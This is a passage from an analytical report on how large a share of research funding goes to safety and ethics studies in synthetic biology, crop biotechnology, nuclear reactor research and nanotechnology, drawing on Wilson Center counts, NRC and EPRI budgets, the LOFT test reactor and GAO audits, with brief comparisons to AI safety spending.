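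The program covers only environmental risk. None of the law's named priorities concerns whether engineered food is safe to eat, or who gains and loses when farmers adopt engineered crops.

The program is also small. NIFA expects to make seven awards in 2026, each lasting two to four years and paying at most $650,000 for research. Seven awards at the maximum would total $4.55 million, so the $5 million may include other costs or one or two more projects. Applicants must choose among five research areas that together cover every kind of engineered organism except humans, which leaves one or two new projects a year for each area.

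The 2026 call shows some change in political priorities. Projects should fit the department's list of priorities, which starts with the profitability of farmers and ranchers, and the titles of two research areas no longer include the word "environmental." The studies it invites are nearly the same as in 2024.

The program has one clear advantage over the genome project's ethics program, whose critics complained that nobody had the job of using its results. Here the law names the users in advance. The Secretary must consult the head of the inspection service when choosing research areas and must coordinate with the Environmental Protection Agency's research office, so a finding about pollen from engineered sorghum has an obvious reader. It is less clear whether such findings have changed decisions. The department's calls describe what regulators want to know, but they do not cite a permit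 that officials granted, refused or altered because of a study the program funded.

### Two counts of synthetic biology

The Wilson Center wrote in 2016 that the US federal government had "no overarching picture" of its funding for synthetic biology, so the center's researchers pieced one together from grant databases.

The Wilson Center's *Trends in Synthetic Biology Research Funding in the United States and Europe* (2010) describes its researchers' first attempt to count this funding. They searched grant databases for the phrase "synthetic biology", added up the grants and spread each one evenly over its lifetime. Where a database gave no amount, they wrote to the scientist or the agency, and they filed a freedom of information request for several Agriculture Department grants. They counted about $430 million since 2005, with around 4 percent going to research on ethical, legal and social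 implications (ELSI) and nothing to risk assessment, and the trade press repeated these figures. The risk assessment figure came from a separate search for studies of accidental releases, deliberate uses in the open, and very unlikely events with catastrophic results.

The 4 percent comes from an odd calculation. Most of the $430 million came from the Department of Energy, which had not released a list of projects. A source there said it would not be unreasonable to count the whole budgets of two genomics programs as synthetic biology. The researchers doubted this and halved the department's figures, but they counted in full the $15 million that one of those programs had budgeted for ELSI research. That $15 million made up nearly all of the $15.9 million they found.

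Treating the two sums alike halves the share:

| Treatment of the Department of Energy | ELSI research | All research | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half its research, all its ELSI money (Wilson Center's method) | $16.0 million | $430 million | 3.7% |
| Half of both | $8.5 million | $430 million | 2.0% |
| All of both | $16.0 million | About $780 million | 2.0% |
| None of either | $1.0 million | About $90 million | 1.1% |

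The field seems to match the genome project's commitment to ethics if we use the first row, but it seems to pay little attention to ethics if we use the last, which covers the grants that the researchers could identify individually. The researchers put the share in Europe at about 2 percent of $160 million.

The second count is in the Wilson Center's *U.S. Trends in Synthetic Biology Research Funding* (2015). It put federal spending at about $820 million from 2008 to 2014, with less than 1 percent for risk research and about 1 percent for ELSI research. The researchers identified four risk projects, all funded by the National Science Foundation, worth $1.8 million in total. As a share, that is

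$1.8 million ÷ $820 million ≈ 0.22 percent.

"Less than one percent" is a generous way to describe it.

They found 23 ELSI research projects since 2006, worth about $8 million. Eight of these, worth around $3 million, dealt only partly with synthetic biology or with ethical and social questions, and many of them only mentioned ethics training for graduate students. Without the eight, the ELSI share falls to roughly 0.6 percent.

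The second count must have left out the $15 million that the first attributed to the Department of Energy, because its total for ELSI research since 2006 is smaller than that. Adding the money back would raise the second count's ELSI share from 1 percent to nearly 3 percent, so the two counts don't show that the share fell from 4 percent to 1 percent in five years.

The denominator changed as well. The first count included half the funding for the two Energy Department programs, which came to at least $115 million for 2008. In the second, the researchers counted mainly a newer and narrower program, Biosystems Design, at around $30 million a year, and described all federal funding in 2008 as "almost negligible". So the same institution gave two very different totals for that year. Both reports warn that the figures are uncertain, though people who quote the percentages usually omit this warning.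 The second report also encourages agencies to supply more accurate data.

### What a search for one phrase misses

The second count included only projects that used the words "synthetic biology" in their title or summary. Scientists choose those words partly based on fashion and what funders want to read. The researchers suspected that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) used the term differently from other agencies, and that their $120 million figure for the NIH was too low. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative research for the military, did not use the phrase in its budget until 2011, though it was paying for work on "synthetic cells" before then.

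The Agriculture Department's risk grants fund research on whether engineered organisms survive, spread and pass on their genes, which is much of what a regulator would want to know about a synthetic microbe. At the 2015 level of about $4 million a year, the program would have spent about $28 million over the seven years of the second count, more than fifteen times the risk research that the Wilson Center found. Yet none of the four risk projects came from the department. Most of its grants concerned ordinary engineered crops and did not belong in the count. But knowledge of how an engineered bacterium behaves in soil is useful whatever its makers call their field, so the count probably understates the relevant research. If the grants were included, a fair denominator would also have to include crop biotechnology.

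Military spending creates a larger gap. DARPA supplied nearly 60 percent of federal funding in 2014, and the researchers had to estimate its share from budget documents that describe whole programs. For the rest of the Defense Department, they assumed that half of each relevant program was synthetic biology, which added about $200 million to the total. They would not have seen a safety study inside any of these programs.

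In 2015 two teams published ways to make bacteria depend on a nutrient that does not exist in nature, so that any escaped bacteria would die. The Department of Energy and DARPA helped pay for this work through grants with wider purposes, and nobody could tell how much had gone to the safety feature. Such built-in safety work may be more valuable than a separate study of escape, because it can change the organism that everyone else uses.

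The share of spending that goes to risk research remains very low under different assumptions. One of the grants behind the bacteria, from the Department of Energy, was worth $3 million, and counting all of it as risk research raises the share only to about 0.6 percent. Removing the uncertain $200 million of military spending from the denominator alone gives 0.3 percent. To reach the 2 percent that Congress requires for agricultural biotechnology, the researchers would have had to miss more than $14 million of risk research, about eight times what they found. An omission that large is possible, because they could see little of the defense budget.

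The ELSI share is much less certain. It ranges from roughly 0.6 to 3 percent, depending on how one treats a few grants and one Energy Department budget line.

The Wilson Center compared its results with the 5 percent requirement for genome research and with nanotechnology, where it put risk research at around 3.5 percent and ELSI research at around 2 percent. The genome figure is a legal minimum, and the nanotechnology figures came from agencies classifying their own projects, a practice that auditors later examined. Outsiders searching for a phrase will usually find less research than an agency reports for itself, so the method may explain part of the gap. Todd Kuiken, who worked on the project, also gave a commercial reason for closing the gap, saying in the Wilson Center's announcement that neglecting risks and ethics could affect public acceptance and the growth of the market.

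### Containment costs far more than research on it

The crop rule and the Wilson Center's counts both leave out most of what biologists spend on safety. The operating costs of a laboratory that handles dangerous microbes include sealed rooms, filtered air, safety cabinets and equipment to sterilize waste, as well as people to train staff, inspect the rooms and keep the records that regulators demand. Biosafety research covers questions such as which procedures cause the most infections or how often a type of glove tears, and it can cost far less.

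The National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility in Kansas, where the Agriculture Department studies dangerous livestock diseases, cost about $1.25 billion to build, enough to fund the department's risk grants for 250 years at the 2026 rate. Only part of that money went to safety, since any laboratory needs benches and offices. The airtight rooms protect the surrounding farms, but they are also necessary for the research to take place.

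The cost of containment is hard to find in grant records because much of it is overhead. Universities typically add a percentage to each grant to cover buildings, maintenance and compliance offices, and often safety staff as well. A search of project titles would miss a biosafety officer paid from the overhead on many unrelated grants. Congress sometimes limits overhead, and on the Agriculture Department's risk grants the limit was 14 percent of the federal money in 1994 and 19 percent in 2000.

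Officials also treat containment as a substitute for studying risk. Under the rules printed in USDA's 1994 call, a project normally needed no environmental assessment if it took place in a laboratory or greenhouse where "research practices and safeguards prevent environmental impacts". This is sensible when the safeguards work. The project then does not have to study what the organism would do outside, and the cost moves from the research budget to the building and its procedures.

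Suppose a government funds 50 laboratories at $20 million a year each, and each spends 15 percent of its budget on containment, for a total of $150 million out of $1 billion. The government also spends $2 million a year on research into how laboratory accidents happen. That research is 0.2 percent of spending, while all safety work is 15.2 percent. The research share is much smaller because all 50 laboratories can use the same study, but each needs its own filters and trained staff.

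People who cite biology as an example of caution for AI developers are usually thinking of sealed laboratory rooms. The Wilson Center's figure of a fraction of 1 percent doesn't support that comparison because it excludes spending on those rooms. A comparable figure for AI would include the cost of running untested models on isolated computers, as well as the salaries of researchers who study how models fail.

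High operating costs do not justify a tiny research budget, though, because a field that spends more on precautions gains more from knowing which of them work. In the example, a study that let the laboratories drop a useless precaution costing 2 percent of their containment budget would save $3 million a year, more than the whole research program costs. Without such research, the laboratories may keep paying for measures that do little while missing the errors that cause most accidents.

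## Nuclear power: what the budget records show about reactor safety research

The three main American sponsors of civilian nuclear research put about 37 percent of their money into safety in 1986, several times the share in any of the genetics or biotechnology programs. The figure comes from budget records rather than a legal minimum or a search of project titles. It describes a mature industry, seven years after the accident at Three Mile Island. The records for the 1950s and 1960s, when nuclear power was a new technology, are much sparser.

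The 37 percent figure combines three very different budgets. The government's nuclear regulator spent nearly all of its research money on safety, while the Department of Energy, which was developing new reactors, spent less than a tenth.

### What happens when a reactor loses its water

Reactor safety research is the study of what happens inside a nuclear plant when equipment fails, and of whether the plant's defenses will keep radioactive material away from people. For decades, much of the American work concerned one type of accident, the loss of coolant.

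In a pressurized water reactor, the most common type, pumps push water past hot uranium fuel at a pressure high enough to stop it from boiling. If a large pipe breaks, the accident can go through five stages:

1. The pressure drops, and much of the water turns to steam and rushes out through the break.
2. The chain reaction stops, but the fuel keeps producing heat because the fragments of split atoms are radioactive. Just after shutdown this heat is around 6 percent of the reactor's full power.
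3. With little water left to carry the heat away, the fuel rods get hotter. Their metal cladding weakens and reacts with the steam, which produces still more heat.
4. The emergency core cooling system pumps in new water, which has to refill the bottom of the reactor vessel and then rise through the hot core.
5. If the water comes too late, the fuel melts and releases radioactive material. Only the vessel and the containment building around it can then protect the public.

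Engineers found the fourth stage especially hard to predict. Steam from the core can hold back the incoming water, and some of the water may escape through the broken pipe. Researchers could not break a pipe in a commercial plant, so they tested separate parts of the system and built small models of the whole system. They used the results to check computer programs, known as codes, that calculate how a full-size plant would behave. A faulty code could lead a designer to trust a cooling system that would fail, or to pay for equipment that the plant did not need.

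### The first two decades

From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for both promoting commercial nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999* (Walker, 2000) describes these duties as in many respects incompatible. The Commission offered to do research in its own laboratories if power companies paid to build the plants, and its officials worried that strict rules would drive the companies away. Commissioner Willard Libby warned in 1955 that nuclear power might be "killed" by "unnecessary regulation".

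The Commission also let companies start building before it had settled every safety question. At the time, engineers had little experience with how radiation would affect reactor materials or how long steel would last under stress in a reactor. In 1956 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, concluded that it had too little information to be sure that an advanced reactor planned near Detroit would be safe, but the Commission still granted the construction permit.

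A reliable yearly total for safety research in this period is hard to find. One reason is that the Commission's regulators had no research budget of their own, according to *Proving the Principle*, the Idaho National Laboratory's history of the site where the government tested reactors. The division that developed new reactors also controlled the budget for safety experiments, so the two kinds of work competed for the same money.

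The best substitute for a yearly total is the cost of individual facilities. GAO's *Cost, Schedule, And Design Aspects Of Selected Atomic Energy Commission Construction Projects* (1971), an audit that the General Accounting Office made for Congress, gives the Commission's estimates for three test reactors:

| Test reactor | Purpose | Construction estimate when authorized | Estimate in June 1970 |
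|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of Fluid Test Facility | Safety: loss of coolant | $17.6 million | $35.0 million |
| Power Burst Facility | Safety: how fuel fails | $8.1 million | $16.1 million |
| Fast Flux Test Facility | Development of breeder reactors | $87.5 million | $102.8 million |

Breeder reactors, which produce more nuclear fuel than they use, were the Commission's highest priority in civilian nuclear power. One breeder test reactor was going to cost twice as much as the two safety reactors combined. The safety reactors accounted for only about 4 percent of the $1.3 billion that Congress appropriated for the Commission's construction projects from 1965 to 1971. That percentage is a poor measure of the share spent on safety, because the $1.3 billion also paid for facilities such as particle accelerators and the figure leaves out the cost of running experiments. But it gives no reason to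 think that the young nuclear program spent anything like 37 percent on safety.

Both of these reactors were genuine safety research projects, but the Commission also hoped that the results would let companies spend less on precautions. It believed that ignorance about loss-of-coolant accidents had led to overcautious rules on design and location, which were imposing "significant economic penalties" on nuclear power. It justified the Power Burst Facility similarly, saying that designers were adding complex safety features that might be unnecessary.

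### The Loss-of-Fluid Test reactor

The Loss-of-Fluid Test reactor, or LOFT, was a small pressurized water reactor that engineers built in Idaho to put through accidents. INL's *The Shaw Effect*, a chapter of the laboratory's history, describes the original plan. Operators would break an 18-inch coolant pipe, cut off the cooling water and let the fuel melt, while instruments measured how much radioactive material escaped. Construction began in October 1964, and the laboratory expected to run the test in the winter of 1968.

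The project had problems almost from the start. Commercial designers switched to a different metal for fuel cladding, so the LOFT engineers had to change their fuel and redo their safety studies. Builders then found a bed of lava rock under the site, and redesigning the bottom of the containment vessel took about 18 months. Milton Shaw, who directed reactor development at the Commission, stopped the work to impose stricter quality control. By November 1970 the facility was only 59 percent complete, and the Commission had replaced the contractor in charge.

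There was also a dispute about what LOFT should test. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had asked in 1966 for better emergency cooling systems and for vigorous research on molten cores. Some engineers wanted to study a meltdown directly and learn how to contain it. Shaw and others thought reliable backup systems could prevent meltdowns, and that studying an accident that would never happen was a waste of money. In May 1967 the Commission sided with Shaw. It canceled the meltdown test and told the project to concentrate on emergency cooling, which required an almost complete redesign.

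The estimates and reported costs rose accordingly:

| Date | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | $17.6 million | Construction, as Congress authorized it |
| 1970 | $35.0 million | Construction, as the Commission re-estimated it |
| 1971 | $48 million | Expected operating costs through June 1972, originally about $19 million through 1969 |
| 1975 | More than $155 million | All costs to date, before the first test |
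| 1983–86 | $93 million | A later series of tests with international funding |

The last two rows add up to about $250 million. LOFT's full cost must be considerably higher, since that sum leaves out almost everything the government spent between 1975 and 1982, when it ran most of the tests. A single test in 1978 cost $10 million, according to Time magazine. Even so, LOFT cost far less than the breeder program, on which, according to GAO, the government had spent about $1.8 billion by mid-1974.

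LOFT's cost overruns show a weakness in measuring commitment to safety by share of spending. Money for redesigning a vessel around lava rock is budgeted as safety research, just like money for experiments. The delays therefore made the government appear more committed to safety while they postponed the results.

Kerr (1975), replying to the auditors as chairman of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, wrote that LOFT's large costs had led directly or indirectly to gaps in several other areas of safety work. He described research on meltdowns as almost completely absent. The government planned to spend $500,000 on it in 1976, about 1 percent of the previous year's safety research budget. GAO's *This Country's Most Expensive Light Water Reactor Safety Test Facility* (1976) collects five consultants' answers to questions from a Senate committee, one of which was why nobody was using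 LOFT for a meltdown experiment.

#### What the tests found

LOFT produced 50 megawatts of heat, a small fraction of a commercial reactor's output. *Loss-of-fluid test (LOFT) facility*, a conference paper on its design, explains that engineers scaled it so that the main events of an accident would happen in the same order and at about the same speed as in a full-size plant. Operators first ran six tests without nuclear heat from the core, finishing in April 1978, according to *Overview of the LOFT experimental program*. The first test with a working nuclear core followed late that year. Until then, critics could say that no emergency core cooling system had ever had a real test.

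Counts of the experiments differ. *An account of the OECD LOFT Project* reports 44, of which the US regulator ran 36 from 1976 to 1982 and the international program ran eight. INL's *Loss of Fluid Test Facility* reports 38 accident scenarios from 1978 to 1985. INL probably left out the six tests without nuclear heat.

The most useful result was evidence that the codes worked. By the end of 1980, LOFT's managers had designed tests that simulated the Three Mile Island accident and checked the codes' predictions. Another test reproduced an incident at a power plant in Arkansas. According to INL, the tests together persuaded former doubters that the laboratory's results could apply to commercial plants. The industry was skeptical of the laboratory's codes at first but later used them widely.

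In July 1985 the operators finally melted some fuel, as originally planned. They traced the radioactive products and compared the results with predictions. The results suggested that even if a containment building failed, the public would probably receive much less radiation than in the most extreme theoretical scenarios.

This favorable account comes mostly from the laboratory that ran the tests, but the industry's use of the codes is good evidence that the work had practical value. The work's effect on the design of American plants is more doubtful. Power companies were already running dozens of large reactors by the time of LOFT's first nuclear test. In 1969 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had said that nobody had identified a decision about the design or operation of large reactors that the experiments would settle. Kerr was more hopeful in 1975, but he expected LOFT to provide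 checks on the codes rather than data that engineers could apply directly to a commercial plant.

### The rise and fall of the regulator's budget

In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission and gave its regulatory work to a new agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC received its own research program, so reactor regulators now controlled a large budget for studying the dangers of reactors. The split also makes it much easier to calculate the share of research spending that went to safety.

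National Academies' *Sponsors of Commercial Nuclear Research and Development* gives the NRC's research spending for three years. The conversion to 1985 prices uses the index implied by the Academies' figures for the power companies' research:

| Fiscal year | NRC research | In 1985 dollars | Share going to the Idaho laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | $52 million | About $98 million | About 40% |
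| 1981 | $209 million | About $255 million | 39% |
| 1986 (planned) | $109 million | A little under $109 million | Less than 18% |

The budget quadrupled in six years and then fell by almost half in five. Adjusted for inflation, it grew to about two and a half times its 1975 level, then fell nearly back to that level.

Spending on LOFT was already growing in 1975, four years before the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, when a plant in Pennsylvania lost coolant and part of its core melted. That growth came out of the earlier dispute over emergency cooling, which had given LOFT its purpose, so the accident alone does not explain the peak. The Idaho laboratory, where LOFT was the largest expense, received about $21 million from the NRC in 1975 and $82 million in 1981, an increase that made up nearly two fifths of the growth in the whole research budget.

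The power companies' regular budget for joint nuclear research also did not jump after the accident. They fund this research through the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which they founded in 1972. Adjusted for inflation, EPRI's nuclear budget peaked at $77 million in 1978, the year before Three Mile Island, and was about $71 million in both 1979 and 1980. These totals cover all of EPRI's nuclear research, so safety work may have grown within them. The companies also responded outside the regular budget, notably with a joint project on severe accidents that developed new computer models and analyzed four plants.

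The accident had a clearer effect on what researchers studied. In 1975 the NRC's program was spending most of its money on research into the sudden break of a very large pipe. At Three Mile Island, water instead escaped through a relief valve that had stuck open, and operators who misunderstood their instruments cut back the emergency cooling. Afterward the NRC moved money toward research on smaller leaks, melting fuel and the behavior of containment buildings. The NRC's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 1984/85* (1983) also lists work on control room displays, human error and estimates of accident probability. Spending on the probability research doubled between 1981 and 1986, even as the program's total spending fell.

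A larger safety share before 1979 might not have prepared the industry any better, because most of the extra money could have gone to more tests of large pipe breaks. Research on molten cores, which Kerr's committee had wanted since 1966, would have cost little compared with LOFT.

The fall in the NRC's research spending after 1981 had more to do with budgets than with any finding that reactors had become safer. Congress cut the agency's research money, and the agency absorbed the cut largely by ending its support for LOFT and reducing work at other test facilities. It also canceled its research on advanced reactors. Payments to the Idaho laboratory fell by more than $60 million, about three fifths of the total reduction. Power companies were still bringing new reactors into service, so spending would have risen if it had followed the number of operating reactors.

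The NRC's budget documents list $220 million for the research office in 1982 and a request for $200 million for 1984. These sums include salaries and other staff costs, so they are not directly comparable with the Academies' figures. Research accounted for 47 percent of the NRC's spending in 1982.

### The safety share in 1986

The National Academies list spending by the NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI, but they don't combine the figures into a safety share. We calculated the shares below from their totals.

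| Sponsor | All civilian nuclear research | Safety research | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC | $109 million | Nearly all | Nearly 100% |
| Department of Energy | $182 million | Less than $17 million | Less than 10% |
| EPRI | $65 million | About $22 million | About a third |

If we count all of the NRC's research as safety work, along with a third of EPRI's, and nothing from the Department of Energy, the combined share is

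($109 million + $22 million) ÷ $356 million ≈ 37 percent.

Leaving the Department of Energy out of the numerator slightly understates the safety share. At least 70 percent of its money went to advanced reactors, and another 21.5 percent to cleaning up after Three Mile Island and LOFT. That left 9.5 percent, or about $17 million, of which only a small part went to safety research on existing reactors. Counting the whole $17 million as safety research would raise the combined share to 42 percent.

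The department listed about $50 million under the safety of existing reactor types, mostly for the two cleanups. Some of this could reasonably count as safety research, because engineers who examined the damaged core at Three Mile Island learned how a real meltdown had developed. Counting all $50 million would bring the combined share to 51 percent.

The choice of denominator can change the safety share even more. The $356 million excludes three other Department of Energy programs: uranium enrichment, reactors for naval ships, and the disposal of highly radioactive waste. According to the National Academies, each was larger than the NRC's entire research program. Adding them, at $109 million or more each, brings the total to more than $680 million and lowers the safety share to 19 percent or less, assuming that none of the added money paid for safety research.

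That assumption is questionable for waste disposal, whose main purpose is to keep dangerous material away from people for a very long time. If the waste program counts as safety work and each of the three programs was only as large as the NRC's, the share returns to about 35 percent. Anyone comparing this with AI would have to decide whether to count AI spending on military systems and chip supply, the nearest equivalents to naval reactors and enriched fuel.

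For a comparison with research on civilian reactors, 37 percent is the most sensible figure, but it still omits several groups:

- **Reactor manufacturers.** The Academies believed that companies such as Westinghouse and General Electric spent tens of millions of dollars a year on safety research. The companies kept the details secret.
- **Engineering firms and parts suppliers.** The firms that designed plants probably spent less than $10 million on safety research. There was no estimate for makers of pumps and valves.
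- **Individual power companies.** Some of the larger ones ran their own studies in addition to paying for EPRI's.
- **Owners groups.** Power companies with similar equipment paid jointly for about $16 million of research on problems such as earthquakes and hydrogen explosions.
- **The NRC's licensing staff.** They paid for at least $10 million of safety research outside the research office.

These omissions could raise or lower the share. Suppose the manufacturers spent $50 million on safety research. Including them would raise the combined share to about 40 percent if their whole research budget was $100 million, but lower it to about 30 percent if that budget was $250 million. The Academies also combine the government's plans for fiscal year 1986 with EPRI's spending in calendar year 1985, though this affects the share much less.

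### Safety that the research budgets leave out

A nuclear plant's containment building, spare pumps and emergency generators exist mainly for safety. Power companies pay for them as part of the plant, so none of that cost appears in the $356 million.

Kerr's committee considered preventing accidents more important than limiting their consequences. In 1966 it asked for better-made pipes and vessels, more frequent inspections and better ways to detect leaks. Apart from the research needed to develop them, these measures are mostly construction and maintenance, so the safety work that the committee ranked highest is largely missing from the research budgets.

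As with drug trials, the cost of such measures is hard to divide between safety and reliability, because a stronger pipe also reduces the time a plant is shut down for repairs. EPRI's research has the same overlap, since most of it aimed to make plants cheaper and more reliable, with greater safety as a possible by-product. Counting that work as safety research would greatly increase EPRI's one-third share, though the companies would have had good commercial reasons to do it anyway.

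Including plant construction would also make the denominator much larger. Suppose power companies spent $10 billion in a year on building reactors, including $2 billion on safety equipment. The $131 million of safety research would then be just over 1 percent of all nuclear spending, while safety research and equipment together would be about 21 percent. The 37 percent figure therefore reflects little of the industry's safety effort, just as counts of biosafety research leave out the sealed laboratories.

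### The regulator's research in 2026 and 2027

The NRC's research budget is now far smaller. NRC's *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2026* requested $42.1 million for research on operating reactors, and Congress provided slightly more. NRC's *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027* asks for substantially less, for both operating and new reactors:

| NRC research, including staff costs | 2025 enacted | 2026 enacted | 2027 request |
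|---|---|---|---|
| Operating reactors | $37.6 million | $42.6 million | $36.0 million |
| New reactors | $22.9 million | $19.1 million | $14.7 million |
| Both | $60.5 million | $61.7 million | $50.7 million |

The NRC's 2027 request would cut reactor research by 18 percent in a year and the agency's whole budget by 8 percent. Consumer prices have more than tripled since 1981, so in real terms the NRC would have less than a tenth of the research money it had at the peak. Reactor research would be under 6 percent of the agency's budget, whereas its research office received 47 percent in 1982.

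Some of the decline makes sense. The industry has decades of operating experience, and researchers don't need to repeat the LOFT tests every year to use the codes that came out of them. A mature technology may need less new research to stay equally safe. The appropriate share may therefore change a great deal over a technology's life, which is a reason to distrust any comparison between a young program and an old one.

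The cut to research on new reactors is harder to explain this way, because many of the proposed designs do not use ordinary water cooling and have little commercial experience. The NRC says it needs to move resources from preparing for these reactors to reviewing applications, and it expects to review seven applications to build advanced reactors in 2027. The request reduces work on subjects including computer models, instruments and very small reactors. Reviewers will have to rely more on existing research and on what applicants submit, although the staff moved to licensing will also examine safety.

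The government's safety share has fallen along with the NRC's budget. In 1986, NRC research made up 37 percent of combined NRC and Department of Energy research spending (coincidentally the same percentage as for all three sponsors). For 2027, the White House requested $1.5 billion for the department's nuclear energy office, according to Nuclear News' *Proposed FY 2027 DOE, NRC budgets ask for less* (2026). The NRC's reactor research would be about 3 percent on that base.

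The two percentages aren't fully comparable, since the $1.5 billion also pays for running laboratories and other non-research work. The share is 10 percent if we count only the Department of Energy's requests for reactor demonstrations and fuel research, about $445 million. It falls to little more than 1 percent if we add the $2.39 billion in the department's *Naval Reactors FY 2027 Congressional Justification* to the $1.5 billion.

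All three figures leave out safety research by the Department of Energy, which recently resumed experiments on loss-of-coolant accidents. Nuclear Engineering International reports that researchers in Idaho have built a capsule that holds a fuel sample in water and drains the water quickly while a test reactor heats the fuel. Their experiment was the first of its kind in the United States in more than 35 years.

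## Nanotechnology: reported shares and what auditors found

The US government spent about 3 percent of its nanotechnology research money on studying the technology's risks in 2006, about 7 percent in the mid-2010s and 2.4 percent in 2024. These percentages come from reports that the government publishes each year, whereas the nuclear share has to be pieced together from several sponsors' budgets. Nanotechnology has the longest published yearly record of any benchmark program. Auditors have checked that record twice, and both times they found that more than a sixth of the money agencies had reported as risk research had gone, or may have gone, to something else.

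Nanotechnology is the control of matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometers. A sheet of paper is about 100,000 nanometers thick. Some materials behave differently at this scale. Copper becomes transparent, and platinum, normally inert, speeds up chemical reactions. Manufacturers have put nanoscale materials into sunscreens, stain-resistant clothing and food packaging.

The small size also creates possible dangers. *Nanotechnology* (2008), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that some of these materials can get inside cells, and some may pass from the blood into the brain. Some animal studies have linked certain carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon, to lasting scars in the lungs. A second GAO audit, *Nanotechnology* (2012), adds that a hazardous material poses little risk if few people come into contact with it. Researchers therefore need to know both what a material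 does to the body and how much of it reaches people.

### How agencies report their spending

President Clinton launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, and Congress first funded it in 2001. The initiative has no money of its own. Its budget is the sum of what many federal agencies spend on nanotechnology from their own appropriations, and officials produce the yearly figures in three steps:

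1. Each agency decides which of its projects count as nanotechnology.
2. It divides the money among categories such as basic research, devices, facilities and EHS research (research on environmental, health and safety risks). It may count each dollar only once.
3. The White House budget office collects the agencies' totals, and the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates federal science policy, publishes them.

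For the years the auditors examined, a project belonged in the EHS category only if its main purpose was to understand or reduce the risks of nanotechnology. The budget office reviewed each agency's totals but not the individual projects. The published share therefore depended on program managers' decisions, which nobody outside their agencies routinely checked.

The figures below for 2006 to 2013 come mainly from the Congressional Research Service report *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*. Those for 2014 and 2016 are from the National Science and Technology Council's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President’s 2016 Budget*, and the last three rows are from the council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President’s 2026 Budget* (2026).

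| Fiscal year | Category | Money in the category | All nanotechnology research | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | EHS research | $37.7 million | $1,351 million | 2.8% |
| 2008 | EHS research | $67.9 million | $1,554 million | 4.4% |
| 2010 | EHS research | $90.2 million | $1,913 million | 4.7% |
| 2012 | EHS research | $109.9 million | $1,857 million | 5.9% |
| 2013 | EHS research | $115.1 million | $1,550 million | 7.4% |
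| 2014 | EHS research | $102.1 million | $1,574 million | 6.5% |
| 2016 (request) | EHS research | $105.4 million | $1,495 million | 7.0% |
| 2024 | Responsible development | $53.9 million | $2,248 million | 2.4% |
| 2025 (estimate) | Responsible development | $49.1 million | $2,122 million | 2.3% |
| 2026 (request) | Responsible development | $15.5 million | $1,449 million | 1.1% |

The table contains two series because the government replaced the EHS category with a broader one, "responsible development", between the 2016 and 2026 reports. The broader definition should raise the later shares, so the new name alone does not explain the drop from about 7 percent to 2.4 percent. But agencies also moved some work out of the category, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

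Even within the EHS series, a higher share did not always mean much more research. The share rose from 5.9 percent in 2012 to 7.4 percent in 2013, although EHS spending grew by only about 5 percent. Most of the increase came from a drop in total nanotechnology spending, because the research that the Defense Department reported fell from $426 million to $170 million. If total spending had stayed at its 2012 level, the 2013 share would have been 6.2 percent.

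The government's National Science and Technology Council also published a much higher figure, putting EHS work at "over 10%" of the 2016 request. It added relevant parts of the signature initiatives, which are joint projects by several agencies on subjects such as solar energy and sensors. Ten percent of the request was about $150 million, so the wider count must have included at least $44 million from outside the EHS category. The sensors initiative could account for only part of that, even though some of its work concerned ways to detect nanomaterials in the body and the environment. Its whole budget was $34.5 million, which also paid for using nanotechnology to build better sensors for other purposes.

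The council's cumulative total of nearly $1 billion in EHS spending from 2006 through 2015 is also high, since the yearly figures add up to about $830 million, or $845 million with money from the 2009 economic stimulus.

These figures do not include a separate share for research on social effects, which would be the closest match to the genome project's ethics budget. In 2006 the agencies reported $35.7 million for ethical, legal and social issues, but that sum also paid for education. They later moved research on social implications into the large category for basic research, so its cost can no longer be seen separately.

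### The audit of 2006 spending

By 2007 the Wilson Center had questioned whether the money agencies reported as EHS research funding actually went to such research. Members of Congress asked GAO to investigate, and its auditors examined the five agencies that accounted for 96 percent of the EHS funding reported for 2006.

The auditors reviewed all 119 projects that these agencies had placed in the category. Team members independently judged each project's main purpose from project summaries and grant applications. When a classification looked doubtful, they discussed it with agency officials and sometimes changed their own judgment.

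They concluded that 22 of the projects were not mainly about the risks of nanotechnology:

| Agency | Projects reported | Money reported | Projects rejected | Money rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation | 66 | $21.1 million | 20 | $6.4 million |
| National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health | 23 | $4.3 million | 2 | $0.1 million |
| Three other agencies | 30 | $11.6 million | 0 | $0 |
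| All five | 119 | $37.0 million | 22 | $6.5 million |

Many of the rejected projects used nanotechnology to solve other environmental problems. Some National Science Foundation grants paid for better water filters or ways to clean contaminated soil. The two rejected projects at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) included work on sensors for toxic gases in workplaces. This research could protect people, but it would not show whether nanomaterials were dangerous.

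The mislabeling resulted from a change in categories. Until 2004 the initiative had a category for using nanotechnology to improve the environment, and many of the 22 projects began under it. In 2005 officials adopted new categories that covered the risks of nanotechnology but not its environmental uses. Program managers had to reassign the existing projects, and they chose the category with the most similar name. The auditors did not accuse anyone of deliberately inflating the figures.

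Removing the rejected projects leaves $30.5 million. As a share of all federal nanotechnology research, that is

$30.5 million ÷ $1,351 million ≈ 2.3 percent.

The small amount of EHS money at agencies outside the audit would barely change this result.

The corrected share also leaves out some relevant work. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had no dedicated research budget, used operating funds for 15 studies between 2004 and 2007. One looked at whether tiny particles of titanium dioxide in sunscreen pass through the skin. National Institutes of Health (NIH) researchers who were developing ways to deliver drugs with nanomaterials also learned how toxic the materials were and whether they built up in the body. NIH correctly left this work out of the EHS category because its main purpose was medical. The 2.3 percent therefore measures research that agencies funded mainly to study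 risk, which is less than all the research that could reveal a risk.

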